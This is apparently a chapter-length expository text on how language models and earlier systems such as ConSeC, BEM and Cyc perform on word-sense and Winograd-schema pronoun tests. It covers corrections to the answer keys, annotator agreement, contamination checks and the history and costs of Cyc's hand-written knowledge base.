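Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, had caught up with ConSeC. On a version of the test that Marco Maru and colleagues had corrected in 2022, GPT-4o scored 83.2% after seeing a few examples, and ConSeC scored 83.0%. GPT-4o had no special training for the task, and it did far better on unusual subjects and on items that the older systems had failed.

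Meconi and colleagues also gave 400 randomly chosen items to a human expert. The expert scored 91.25% (365 correct) and GPT-4o scored 82.5% (330 correct). The expert's score alone does not show whether the 35 answers marked wrong were the expert's mistakes, errors in the gold labels, or cases where two WordNet senses fit equally well.

### Errors in the answer key

Philippov and colleagues investigated the labels in the 2022 version, which has 4,917 items. A full review would have been expensive, so they used language models to find suspicious labels. They flagged 363 items where at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label.

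Three professional dictionary writers then reviewed the list. They saw each word in context, along with every sense WordNet offered for it. They did not see the old label or one another's choices, although the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or programs had marked as plausible. A sense became the new label only if at least two reviewers chose it.

The reviewers changed 211 labels. The team also removed 56 items, 27 because at least two reviewers found no acceptable answer and 29 because all three disagreed. Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about companies winning stakes in auctioned "fields", the word was labeled as farmland, although the fields contained oil. Other changes were smaller. For talks held over "the past week", the reviewers changed the label from a period starting on a Sunday to any seven days.

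Philippov and colleagues then tested 57 models. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 95.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.9%. These differences could be due to chance. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 93.4%. The small Phi-4 Mini scored 64.0%, slightly more than the 61.6% for always choosing each word's most common meaning.

To measure the effect of the labels, they scored the same answers against all three answer keys. The comparison covers the 4,861 items that remained after the review, all of them words with more than one sense, so the scores differ from those on the full 2017 test.

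| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| Most common sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

After people corrected the 2017 answer key, GPT-5.5's score for the same answers rose by ten points, and about two-thirds of its apparent errors disappeared. ConSeC gained only three points, so most of its errors were real.

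The review favored language models to some extent, because the lexicographers could change a label only where versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed it. Errors that GPT-5.5 shared with the old labels stayed in the answer key. Claude Fable 5 came out after the team had flagged the items and still gained 3.3 points from the last round of corrections, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. This is some evidence that the corrections did not favor GPT-5.5 in particular, but models trained on similar text tend to make similar choices.

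The reviewers did not check the other 4,554 items. Five model families, not including GPT-5.5's, all rejected the label on 16 of them, and at least four of the five rejected it on 51. This suggests that few errors remain, but only a human review of a random sample could confirm it.

Errors in SemCor had also limited the older systems. Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to relabel all of SemCor for $866. Its labels differed from the human ones on 21% of the words and 30% of the verbs. They then retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC on the new labels, changing nothing else. On the 2017 test, with its original human labels, the three systems improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

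Almost all of the gain came from rarer senses. Accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on items where the right answer was not WordNet's first sense, and fell slightly on the rest. The people who labeled SemCor had apparently chosen the first sense too often, and the systems had learned to do the same. Faults in the training data were therefore part of the reason accuracy had stalled near 80%, although newer network designs brought a similar gain.

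### Distinctions too fine for experts

Even with a corrected key, some items have no clear answer. Philippov and colleagues measured how often their reviewers agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On the 363 flagged items, pairs of reviewers chose the same sense about 54.4% of the time. With chance agreement of about 1.5%, kappa is (0.544 − 0.015) ÷ 0.985, or 0.537. All three reviewers agreed on 35.5% of the items.

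That chance figure is low because it treats every sense of every word as an option for every item. Two people guessing only among the senses offered for each item would agree about 21% of the time. A kappa that accounts for this is even lower, at 0.43.

The reviewers' disagreements on the hardest items in the test show why those items are difficult. In a news report that "there was no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two reviewers took "evidence" to mean grounds for belief, and one chose the legal sense. WordNet also has separate senses of "says" for speaking aloud and for stating an opinion. When a newspaper uses the word to quote a scientist, the text does not show which sense is right, and the difference would matter to few readers.

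Philippov and colleagues therefore merged closely related senses and scored the same choices again:

| Measure | WordNet senses | Merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |
| Claude Fable 5, hard items | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5, hard items | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard items | 64.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.5, all items | 95.6% | 98.7% |

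The hard items in the accuracy rows are the 307 that stayed in the test after review.

Merging senses can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so part of the rise was inevitable. To find out how much, the team merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size. Random merging raised accuracy on the hard items by 9 to 10 points, while the real merging raised it by 19 to 22 points. The real merging thus combined the senses that people and models confuse.

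The choice of groups also affects the result. The groups came from a dictionary for language learners made by Glite, a company where several members of the team work. On the hard items, the three models averaged 87% with these groups, 78% to 81% with three public ways of grouping WordNet's senses, and 66% with the original senses.

With merged senses, the models agreed with the expert reviewers about as much as the reviewers agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.81 against 0.80). With WordNet's own senses, they had agreed less (0.55 against 0.60). The models agreed with one another much more, at 0.93, and sometimes made the same mistake. For example, all three took "negotiation" in "negotiation text" to mean a discussion, while all three reviewers chose the activity of negotiating.

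Skilled readers sometimes choose different WordNet senses for the same use of a word, so a perfect score would require a system to match choices on which they disagree. The expert's 91.25% in 2025 therefore does not measure how well people understand words.

### Harder versions of the task

All these scores come from multiple-choice questions. The model receives the word, the passage and a list of definitions, and it returns the number of one definition. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The model does not have to notice that the word is ambiguous, recall the possible senses or recognize that WordNet lacks the right one. Philippov and colleagues therefore describe their scores as upper limits on what the same models would achieve without the list.

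Mosolova and colleagues had language models sort many uses of a word from SemCor into groups by meaning, without giving them a list of senses. None of the methods that worked without labeled examples, including GPT-4o, did better than putting all the uses of each word into one group.

The scoring helps to explain why. For each use of a word, precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of that sense's uses that are in the group. Suppose a word occurs ten times, nine times in one sense and once in another. Putting every use in one group gives an average precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.90. A program that correctly separates the single different use, but also splits the other nine into groups of five and four, has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.56, for an F-score of 0.71. Since most words in ordinary text have one sense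 or one dominant sense, drawing too many distinctions lowers the score more than drawing none.

Language models did especially badly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.2, compared with 73.0 for PolyLM, a much smaller network designed for the task. The Llama models lost track of the task after about 300 examples, and all the models sometimes refused to do it or asked for a list of senses. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle the long lists better. Results improved when Mosolova and colleagues added hand-made knowledge from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers.

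Zhou and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy without a list of senses when models judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. With broad senses, no list and no written reasoning, six open models averaged 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same models averaged 86.3% when they chose a sense from a list for one sentence at a time. Part of the difference is that a comparison requires the model to interpret two sentences correctly. With WordNet's finer senses, accuracy on the comparisons was only 67.7% without the list and 71.9% with it.

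Another approach is to rate how plausible a sense is instead of marking one sense as correct. In a 2026 competition, systems read short stories with an ambiguous sentence near the end and predicted how plausible people would find a particular word sense, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five people rated each case. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026), in *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, found that the raters disagreed substantially on nearly half of the training cases. The format suits sentences like Bar-Hillel's, in which "pen" almost certainly, but not definitely, means a playpen.

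GPT-4o's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the average human rating when it saw no examples, and 0.755 when it saw several. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that it put the cases in the same order as people did. About 80% of its predictions fell within one standard deviation of the average rating, a range that widens when the raters disagree. Small models had correlations below 0.5 even after special training, and they had the most trouble with cases on which people disagreed.

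Two harder test sets use the same list of senses but leave out the easy items. HardEN contains 476 items that every leading trained system had got wrong, and 42D contains 370 items with rare or specialized senses. In *BALANCER*, Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained small language models on labeled examples, including SemCor, and found that scores rose on the ordinary test but fell on these two sets. Training on text dominated by common senses had made the models more likely to choose them. A high average can therefore hide worse performance on the words readers most need help with.

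### Whether the models had seen the answers

WordNet, the 2017 test and the 2022 corrections are all public, so a language model's training data may include the answers. Memorization cannot fully explain the high scores, because a model that repeated the 2017 labels would match nearly all of them, whereas GPT-5.5 matched 85.4%.

Philippov and colleagues add that models moved toward the corrected labels, which did not exist when the models were trained. The last corrections turned 190 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers into right ones and only five right answers into wrong ones. This is weaker evidence against memorization than it looks, because the lexicographers reviewed only items on which GPT-5.5 had disputed the old label. If GPT-5.5 had memorized a label, it would not have disputed it, and the item would not have reached the reviewers. Most of the published labels were correct, so memorizing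 some of them would have raised the score without this check detecting it.

Zhou and colleagues avoided an older test for this reason and made a new one. But they took its sentences from WordNet's usage examples, which are also public and appear beside the definitions. For GPT-4o, the stories with plausibility ratings are a better safeguard because they came out in 2025, after the model's release. GPT-4o did well on them, which is some evidence that its ability extends beyond text it has seen.

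### Comparing these scores with Cyc's

In Cycorp's 2006 test, TextLearner chose the correct concept for about 40% of the ambiguous words, or 57% when Cyc had that concept. Comparing the 57% with the 57.5% that UKB scored without frequencies, or with GPT-5.5's 95.6%, would not mean much.

| | Cycorp's 2006 test | WordNet test as corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Four Wikipedia articles | News, fiction, technical and other texts |
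| Words scored | 2,096 | 4,861 |
| Possible answers | The Cyc concepts in its lexicon | Every WordNet sense of the word |
| Accuracy of guessing | 33% when the right concept was available | About 25% |
| Words whose right sense was missing | 28% of the total | Removed when two reviewers found no answer |

The last row makes the biggest difference. Missing concepts caused almost half of Cyc's errors, and the WordNet test removes such cases. For example, WordNet gives only one sense for the adjective "mute", which is being unable to speak because of deafness from birth. One test item used the word in a sentence wishing that political leaders were "mute", meaning silent by choice. All three lexicographers declined to answer, so the item was removed. Under the same rule, Cycorp would have dropped 597 of its 2,096 words.

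The systems also started with different information. TextLearner had no labeled examples, BEM and ConSeC were trained on SemCor, and the language models were trained on vast amounts of text that may have included the test. Dividing each score by the accuracy of guessing would not make the scores comparable, because Cyc's concepts and WordNet's senses divide words' meanings differently. Telling a bat in a cave from a baseball bat is much easier than telling two senses of "say" apart, even if a guess is equally likely to be right.

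A fair comparison would have both kinds of system label the same new passages with senses that correspond to Cyc's concepts, much as Barbella and Forbus labeled theirs. It would also keep words for which Cyc has no concept, and credit a system for recognizing that the right sense is missing.

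## Working out what a pronoun refers to

In Lenat's sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" could refer to the police or the demonstrators. Both candidates come from the sentence rather than a dictionary, so picking the most common sense doesn't help. Changing "feared" to "advocated" switches the answer from the police to the demonstrators.

### Winograd's councilmen

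The idea comes from Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), a report adapted from his dissertation, describes city councilmen who refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". The work came out as a book in 1972, and later writers usually quote a version with demonstrators in place of the women.

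Winograd chose women because French has separate masculine and feminine words for "they", so a translator has to decide who is meant. He thought the decision required knowing that councilmen usually favor law and order and are "hardly likely" to be revolutionaries.

Readers use grammar and habits of speech as well as world knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, pointed out that grammar alone shows that "him" is not Arthur in "Arthur wants to see him". By habit, speakers are more likely to use a pronoun for the subject of the previous sentence than for something mentioned in passing. But when Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies and "they" have no money, readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill because they know that the person who invites usually pays.

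Winograd thought it would be foolish, at that stage, to try to give a program everything people know. His own program could only discuss toy blocks on a table, and it asked the user when it could not tell what a phrase meant. Eleven years later, Lenat set out to write down the common-sense knowledge that Winograd's program lacked.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, turned Winograd's example into a test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. They objected that the Turing test rewards deception, since a program can respond with jokes and evasions instead of answers. Each of their questions has one correct answer, so grading doesn't require an expert judge.

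A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the thing mentioned first, will be right about half the time.

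Levesque and colleagues set three conditions for a good schema:

- Readers should find the answer so easily that they don't notice the ambiguity. "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner" fails, because Frank might be pleased for Bill.
- The kinds of thing involved should not settle the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, because pills cannot be pregnant. Cyc's argument constraints would catch this one.
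- Word statistics should not settle it either. A racecar that zooms by a school bus "because it was going so fast" fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. A delivery truck in place of the racecar repairs the schema.

Levesque and colleagues called a schema "Google-proof" if no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably resolve it. In "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given", "she" refers to Susan, but if "given" is changed to "received", it refers to Joan. The two words appear in much the same contexts, so they thought a large collection of text would not help much. For Winograd's sentence about the councilmen, they found it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of the changed word could switch the answer. They thought systems with explicit knowledge were most likely to succeed, but wrote that they would accept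 it if statistics worked better.

Their argument is about the changed word on its own, but a program could compare whole statements. Writers probably describe demonstrators as advocating violence much more often than they do police or councillors, and describe officials as fearing it more often than they do demonstrators. If so, the example that gave the test its name is one of its weaker schemas. The trophy schema is stronger, because both trophies and suitcases can be big or small.

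### Rules for the police sentence

A logical system could choose between the readings with rules like these, which are a reconstruction in Cyc's style:

1. Police(x) and fears(x, violence by y) → x has a reason to arrest y
2. Police(x) and advocates(y, violence) → x has a reason to arrest y

"Because" signals that the second half of the sentence gives a reason for the first half. The system therefore tries each reading and checks whether it gives one:

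| Reading | Reason for the arrest? |
|---|---|
| The police feared violence | Yes, by rule 1, if they feared it from the demonstrators |
| The demonstrators feared violence | None found |
| The police advocated violence | None found |
| The demonstrators advocated violence | Yes, by rule 2 |

In the pen sentences, the wrong reading conflicted with a rule about sizes. The reading in which the police advocate violence doesn't conflict with anything in the sentence, but it leaves the arrest unexplained. The system therefore has to look for an explanation of the arrest under each reading and compare the results. Cyc's engine sometimes misses arguments that exist, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that there is none. The system must also work out whose violence the police feared, which isn't stated in the sentence.

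Both rules have to be defaults that allow exceptions. In many places advocating violence is not in itself a crime, and police who fear violence often arrest nobody. The rejected readings are also possible. Levesque and colleagues imagined a bizarre town whose councillors favor violence and refuse the permit to make that point. Officers might also detain frightened marchers to get them away from a hostile crowd, and a system with a strict rule that police never arrest people for being afraid would misread a report of this.

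"Because" also needs its own rule. In "Pete envies Martin because he is very successful", "he" refers to Martin. If "although" replaces "because", "he" refers to Pete, since success is a reason not to envy others.

Even a system with all these rules would sometimes disagree with human readers. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler. In "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators. The facts about councils and permits are the same as in the active version, but the demonstrators are now the subject. A program that chose the most sensible explanation would pick the council.

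Each schema also needs its own knowledge. One requires knowing that a sack under another sack is hard to move first, and another that people are normally grateful to someone who pays for their education. A logic program described by Arpit Sharma in 2019 solved 84.2% of a set of 285 schema sentences when people translated the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than 50% when an automatic parser did the translation. The program's logic worked, and most of the difficulty lay in giving it the right statements.

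### The missing Cyc result

In 1995 Lenat, one of Cyc's builders, suggested using Cyc as a final "sanity check" on the output of other language programs, which would include checking whether a pronoun's referent made sense.

Davis, who had written most of the schemas, raised the idea again in 2016. He asked Cycorp to show that Cyc could rule out impossible readings, including impossible referents for pronouns. Cyc would not need to beat the best complete system, since showing that it could remove a substantial share of the bad readings would be noteworthy by itself. He also asked for examples with variants that would explain why Cyc "does not go off on the wrong track", and a Winograd schema is a pair of such variants.

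Neither Davis's notes nor the survey of methods by Kocijan and colleagues, which covers logic-based programs as well as neural ones, reports a Cyc score on Winograd schemas. Without a score, the rules above show only that Cyc's kind of reasoning could solve the police sentence, not how many schemas Cyc could solve unaided.

### Scores from 2016 to 2020

The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016, and six systems entered. The first round used 60 pronoun problems taken from existing writing, such as a sentence in *Little Women* in which Mrs. March gives a mother tea "while she dressed the little baby". According to the challenge's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best system scored 58%. The organizers awarded no prize and canceled the second round.

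A score of 58% is about 35 correct answers. Someone guessing between two options on every question would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other entrants had built systems around explicit knowledge, but had included only the knowledge that the published examples required. Those systems did no better than chance on new problems.

Language models then improved quickly on the published schemas. This table gives results for a standard set of 273 sentences:

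| System | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches combined with hand-written rules | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Several small language models together | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, after extra training on pronoun problems | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, after extra training on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, with no extra training | 2020 | 88.3% |

RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT. For comparison, people scored 92.1% in a study that used 143 of the schemas.

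The usual method with a language model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The result can depend heavily on which words are scored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "because" a model assigns "the police" three times the probability of "the demonstrators". Suppose it also assigns "feared violence" twice the probability after "the police" as after "the demonstrators", and "advocated violence" twice the probability after "the demonstrators" as after "the police". Scoring the whole sentence then favors the police by 3 × 2, or 6 to 1, for "feared", which is right, and by 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 to 1, for "advocated", which is wrong. The model gets both sentences right if the tester compares only the probabilities of the words after the inserted name.

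Results also depend on the form of the question. One version of the test asks whether a statement such as "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from the original sentence. In 2018, systems using BERT did no better on this version than always giving the most common answer. The next year, Kocijan and others turned the items back into choices between referents, gave BERT extra training on pronouns, and reached 74.7% accuracy.

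### WinoGrande and its filter

By 2019 the high scores had made researchers suspect that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the schemas. To find out, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a much larger test, *WinoGrande*. They paid people online to write pairs of sentences, each with a blank in place of the pronoun, and gave each writer a word from a randomly chosen how-to article to keep the topics varied. Other workers checked the questions and rejected those they could answer from the words near the blank. About 53,000 questions remained.

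A program called AFLITE then removed questions that were too easy for a machine:

1. The team trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set these aside, and used RoBERTa to turn each remaining question into a vector.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these vectors, and had each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. They removed up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers predicted most reliably, provided that at least 75% of the predictions were right.
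4. They repeated the process on what remained until a round removed fewer than 500.

The filtering left 12,282 questions. In one removed pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, and the program had to decide which of them was "weak" or "strong". "Weak" goes with "beginner" and "strong" with "advanced", so a program can match the positive word with the positive description. In a pair that was kept, Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the program had to decide which of them had "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

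On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. The web-search program and the older language models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. RoBERTa also fell to 50.0% when given only the words around the blank, so answering the questions requires the rest of the sentence.

The gap between RoBERTa and people has at least two causes besides any lack of common sense. The filter used RoBERTa's own vectors, so it selected questions that RoBERTa was likely to get wrong. The human figure comes from a majority vote of three people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. If each voter were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

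RoBERTa stayed at chance on the filtered test after training on the 9,248 filtered questions, but scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered set. The questions that the AFLITE filter discarded as too easy evidently helped RoBERTa answer the hard ones, but it is unclear from the scores whether it gained knowledge about the world or picked up a subtler pattern that the filter missed.

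Kocijan and colleagues criticized the questions themselves. They found that filtering had removed the partner of 56% of the questions, although Sakaguchi and colleagues had reported about a third. Some questions still made the answer obvious. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader must say who had "terrible nerves". Others made little sense, such as one about choosing a knife for a duel. By 2021 a system with extra training had reached 91.3% accuracy.

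### Whether the scores are real

Some of the original schemas can be solved from word associations alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so the verb is enough to show what "it" refers to. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that knew only these associations and guessed the other answers would score about 57%, almost exactly what the web-search program achieved. RoBERTa scored 90.1%, so even if it got all 37 of these sentences right, it must have answered about 89% of the others correctly.

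Associations can also lead a system to the wrong answer. The Winogender test checks whether programs interpret "she" correctly when it refers to someone in a mostly male occupation. One older rule-based program was right 38% of the time when "she" matched the stereotype and 10% when it did not. RoBERTa scored about 97% in both cases after training on WinoGrande.

Scoring by pairs is stricter, because a program gets credit only if it answers both sentences correctly. Guessing earns 25%, and giving the same answer to both sentences earns nothing. The pair score is at most the ordinary accuracy a and at least 2a − 1, since each wrong answer spoils at most one pair. If every sentence has its partner, GPT-2's accuracy of 70.7% implies a pair score between 41% and 71%, and RoBERTa's 90.1% implies at least 80%, far above guessing.

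In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued that lax scoring, patterns left in the data and knowledge leaking from the training sets had all inflated the results. According to Kocijan and colleagues, performance dropped significantly when Elazar's team corrected for these problems. The team's analysis covered systems with extra training on labeled examples, so it does not directly apply to models such as GPT-3 that answered without such training.

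Another objection, that the model may have seen the answers, applies more strongly to GPT-3. The schemas have been on the web since about 2011, and the 2012 paper includes dozens of them with their answers. Extra training can also expose a model to answers. Many researchers used the same collection of pronoun problems for this training, and six of its problems closely resemble sentences in the standard test.

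The best early evidence against leakage comes from 145 test items based on schemas that had never been released. In 2019 a group of RoBERTa models scored 89.0% on them, compared with 96.1% for people and about 65% for always giving the most frequent answer. Memorized answers cannot explain that result, although the models could still have learned patterns in how people write schemas.

### What the authors concluded

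Some people had expected the test to fail. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Others proposed that systems should have to explain their answers. The organizers did not require this because they saw no clear way to grade explanations.

Kocijan and colleagues concede that the critics were right that the test did not measure common sense adequately, though they consider it natural and easy to grade. Only one schema in the collection involves reasoning about what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any draw on crafts or farming. Studies up to 2022 also found that models that picked the right referent often could not pick the right explanation for it. Performance on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Toroghi,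 Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, report a similar gap in newer models that are asked why something is so.

They also drew the stronger conclusion that it had been a mistake to think resolving pronouns requires common-sense knowledge at all. The scores do not establish this, because a model that resolves the trophy sentence may have learned about sizes from text instead of finding a substitute for that knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues allow that a model could "know" that small things fit better into large containers, yet be able to use this only for pronouns. Much of their case against the models rested on mistakes by systems from 2022 or earlier. The scores are much harder to reconcile with Lenat's claim that statistics over text could not resolve the pronouns in such sentences.

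### Translated, reworded and damaged sentences

Translation brings back Winograd's original problem. Translators of the schemas into French and Portuguese had to change some sentences because grammatical gender revealed the answer, and eight had no usable Portuguese version. In 2021, Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich used grammatical gender to test translation systems. In one of their sentences, a gardener uses a shovel more than a rake because "it" was poorly made. "Shovel" is feminine in German and "rake" is masculine, so the program has to choose between *sie* and *er*. The systems often chose wrongly, and their mistakes leaned toward the masculine.

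WinoGrande remained the usual pronoun test for language models. *WinoWhat* (2025), a collection of reworded WinoGrande sentences sorted by the kind of common sense needed to understand them, lists scores of 87.5% for GPT-4, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable. WinoGrande's test answers are not public, so researchers usually report results on a separate set of 1,267 questions with public answers. Newer models may have seen those answers in training, which is one reason to reword the sentences.

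Another way to expose shortcuts is to damage a question so badly that it should be unanswerable. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this with tests of whether one sentence follows from another, for example by deleting every noun or shuffling the words. Older systems had kept much of their accuracy on such input, and so did seven of the eight language models they tried. The exception was a model that reasons before answering. They found no link between a model's exposure to a test and how well its score held up on the damaged version. Their strongest evidence that the models were using shortcuts in the tests rather than remembered answers came from 368 new items they wrote, which no model could have seen.

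The same treatment would suit a Winograd schema. Without its nouns, the trophy sentence has no candidates for the pronoun to refer to, so a model that still answered correctly would be relying on something other than knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

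## Writing knowledge by hand and learning it from text

A program needs some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to work out that a trophy is too big for a suitcase. Cycorp paid trained staff to write this knowledge down. Language models learn it, to the extent that they do, from text whose writers assumed that readers already had it.

### Writing an assertion

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues explained their procedure using the first encyclopedia article they tried, three sentences about coke, the fuel. They worked through five steps:

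1. They recorded what the article states, for example that coke is gray and mostly carbon.
2. They moved each fact to the most general concept for which it holds. They also noticed that coke is hard compared with coal but not with diamonds, so they recorded its hardness relative to other solid fuels.
3. They wrote down what the reader must already know, for example that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that companies run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials.
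4. They added the facts that connect one sentence to the next. The coke article needed almost none. Their example for this step was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." The reader must infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, which is likely because news of famous people travels.
5. They collected questions that someone who had read the article should be able to answer, and added whatever Cyc lacked.

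The team repeated the procedure on each new fact from the third and fourth steps. The process could have continued forever, but the team found that it soon ended in basic facts about physics, economics and human motives.

The second step saved the most work. The team first wrote a long description of irrigation, then moved nearly all of it to the more general concept of transporting. They could then add rain quickly, since rain also transports water to the ground.

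Cycorp's staff later looked for common sense in random texts, at places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." "Its" refers to the horse, but would refer to the barn if "roof" replaced "head". This is a Winograd schema, used as a source of knowledge instead of a test. The schema shows that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads.

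The staff member then generalizes "horses have heads" to "animals have heads" and adds that, by default, anything with a head has only one, two horses do not share a head, and a horse's head is about a tenth the size of its body. One software tool suggests broader versions of an assertion. For example, it can help turn "different horses don't share a leg" into "different physical objects don't share physical parts". A person has to decide where to stop generalizing, because different objects can share an owner or a price.

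Another tool searches for existing assertions that contradict the new one. A contradiction often means that the two assertions belong in different contexts, such as different years. Finally, someone checks that the assertion is true by default, general enough and in the right microtheories. In their study of ResearchCyc, Conesa and colleagues wrote that a trained specialist could easily spend several minutes choosing a microtheory.

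According to Lenat and Marcus, Cycorp's total output generally fell when it experimented with larger teams, because the work became less coherent and the chains of command grew longer.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The 1985 plan had two main phases. Lenat's group would first encode its sample of about 400 articles. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the other 99% of the encyclopedia, about 30,000 articles. For each one, they would copy the closest existing entry and change what differed. To add Britannia metal, for instance, they would start from the entry for pewter. Most articles were one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day and 200 working days a year, this would take 150 person-years.

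The plan depended on the claim that the first few hundred articles would bring out most of common sense and later ones would need little more. In the fall of 1985, each article still needed dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would fall to about one for every ten articles. If it did not fall, they wrote, that would be an interesting finding about common sense.

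This was a good test of the whole approach, but outsiders never learned the result. In 2016 Davis was still asking whether the 400 articles were part of the goal and whether Cycorp was close to achieving it.

Lenat's other forecasts are easier to check:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1986: 250,000 rules would be enough | About a million hand-written assertions by 1995, and the work continued |
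| 1991: about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from staff | About a million hand-written assertions in 1995, plus millions that Cyc had derived from them |
| 2001: 10 million assertions from the public in 2002, and 100 million in total by 2007 | 21.7 million in total by 2016 |

The 1986 estimate put the labor at 350 person-years, according to the University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), though other accounts give 1,000. Even the lower figure allowed almost three hours per rule, so Lenat expected the writing to be slow, but he misjudged how many rules Cyc would need.

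In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc," meaning that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialized fields such as finance and cancer medicine. A new company, Lucid, was selling the technology and developing a personal assistant that would draw on Cyc's general knowledge.

By the standard Lenat set in 1995, Cyc would be done when its hand-written knowledge let it gather the rest by reading. It had not reached that point by 2023, when Lenat and Marcus wrote that software and games had sped up the work, but that people still checked every assertion by hand before it went into the knowledge base.

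### Eight minutes or eighty

The most quoted totals for Cyc are about 30 million assertions, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. They come from Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), which is based on decades of articles, talks and documents. The blogger Tsai (2025) quotes them in *Obituary for Cyc*.

Lenat's last account, written with Marcus, supports two of these figures. It gives "tens of millions" of assertions and 2,000 person-years, but no cost. The agreement is not an independent check, since Liu relied largely on what Lenat and Cycorp had said. The 2,000 figure may also be a rough estimate made by multiplying staff by years, as Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a project of 50 people over four decades.

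The Mannheim slides give a different figure of about 1,000 person-years by June 2017, along with 21 million assertions and 120 million dollars. If both labor figures were right, Cycorp would have used as much labor in the next six years as in the first 33, which would have taken more than 160 people. The sources probably counted different kinds of work.

If a person-year is 2,000 hours, Liu's totals imply an average time per assertion of:

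2,000 × 2,000 × 60 minutes ÷ 30,000,000 = 8 minutes

The average cost is about $6.70. Lenat and Marcus counted programmers' time in the 2,000 person-years, so the average time spent writing must have been shorter.

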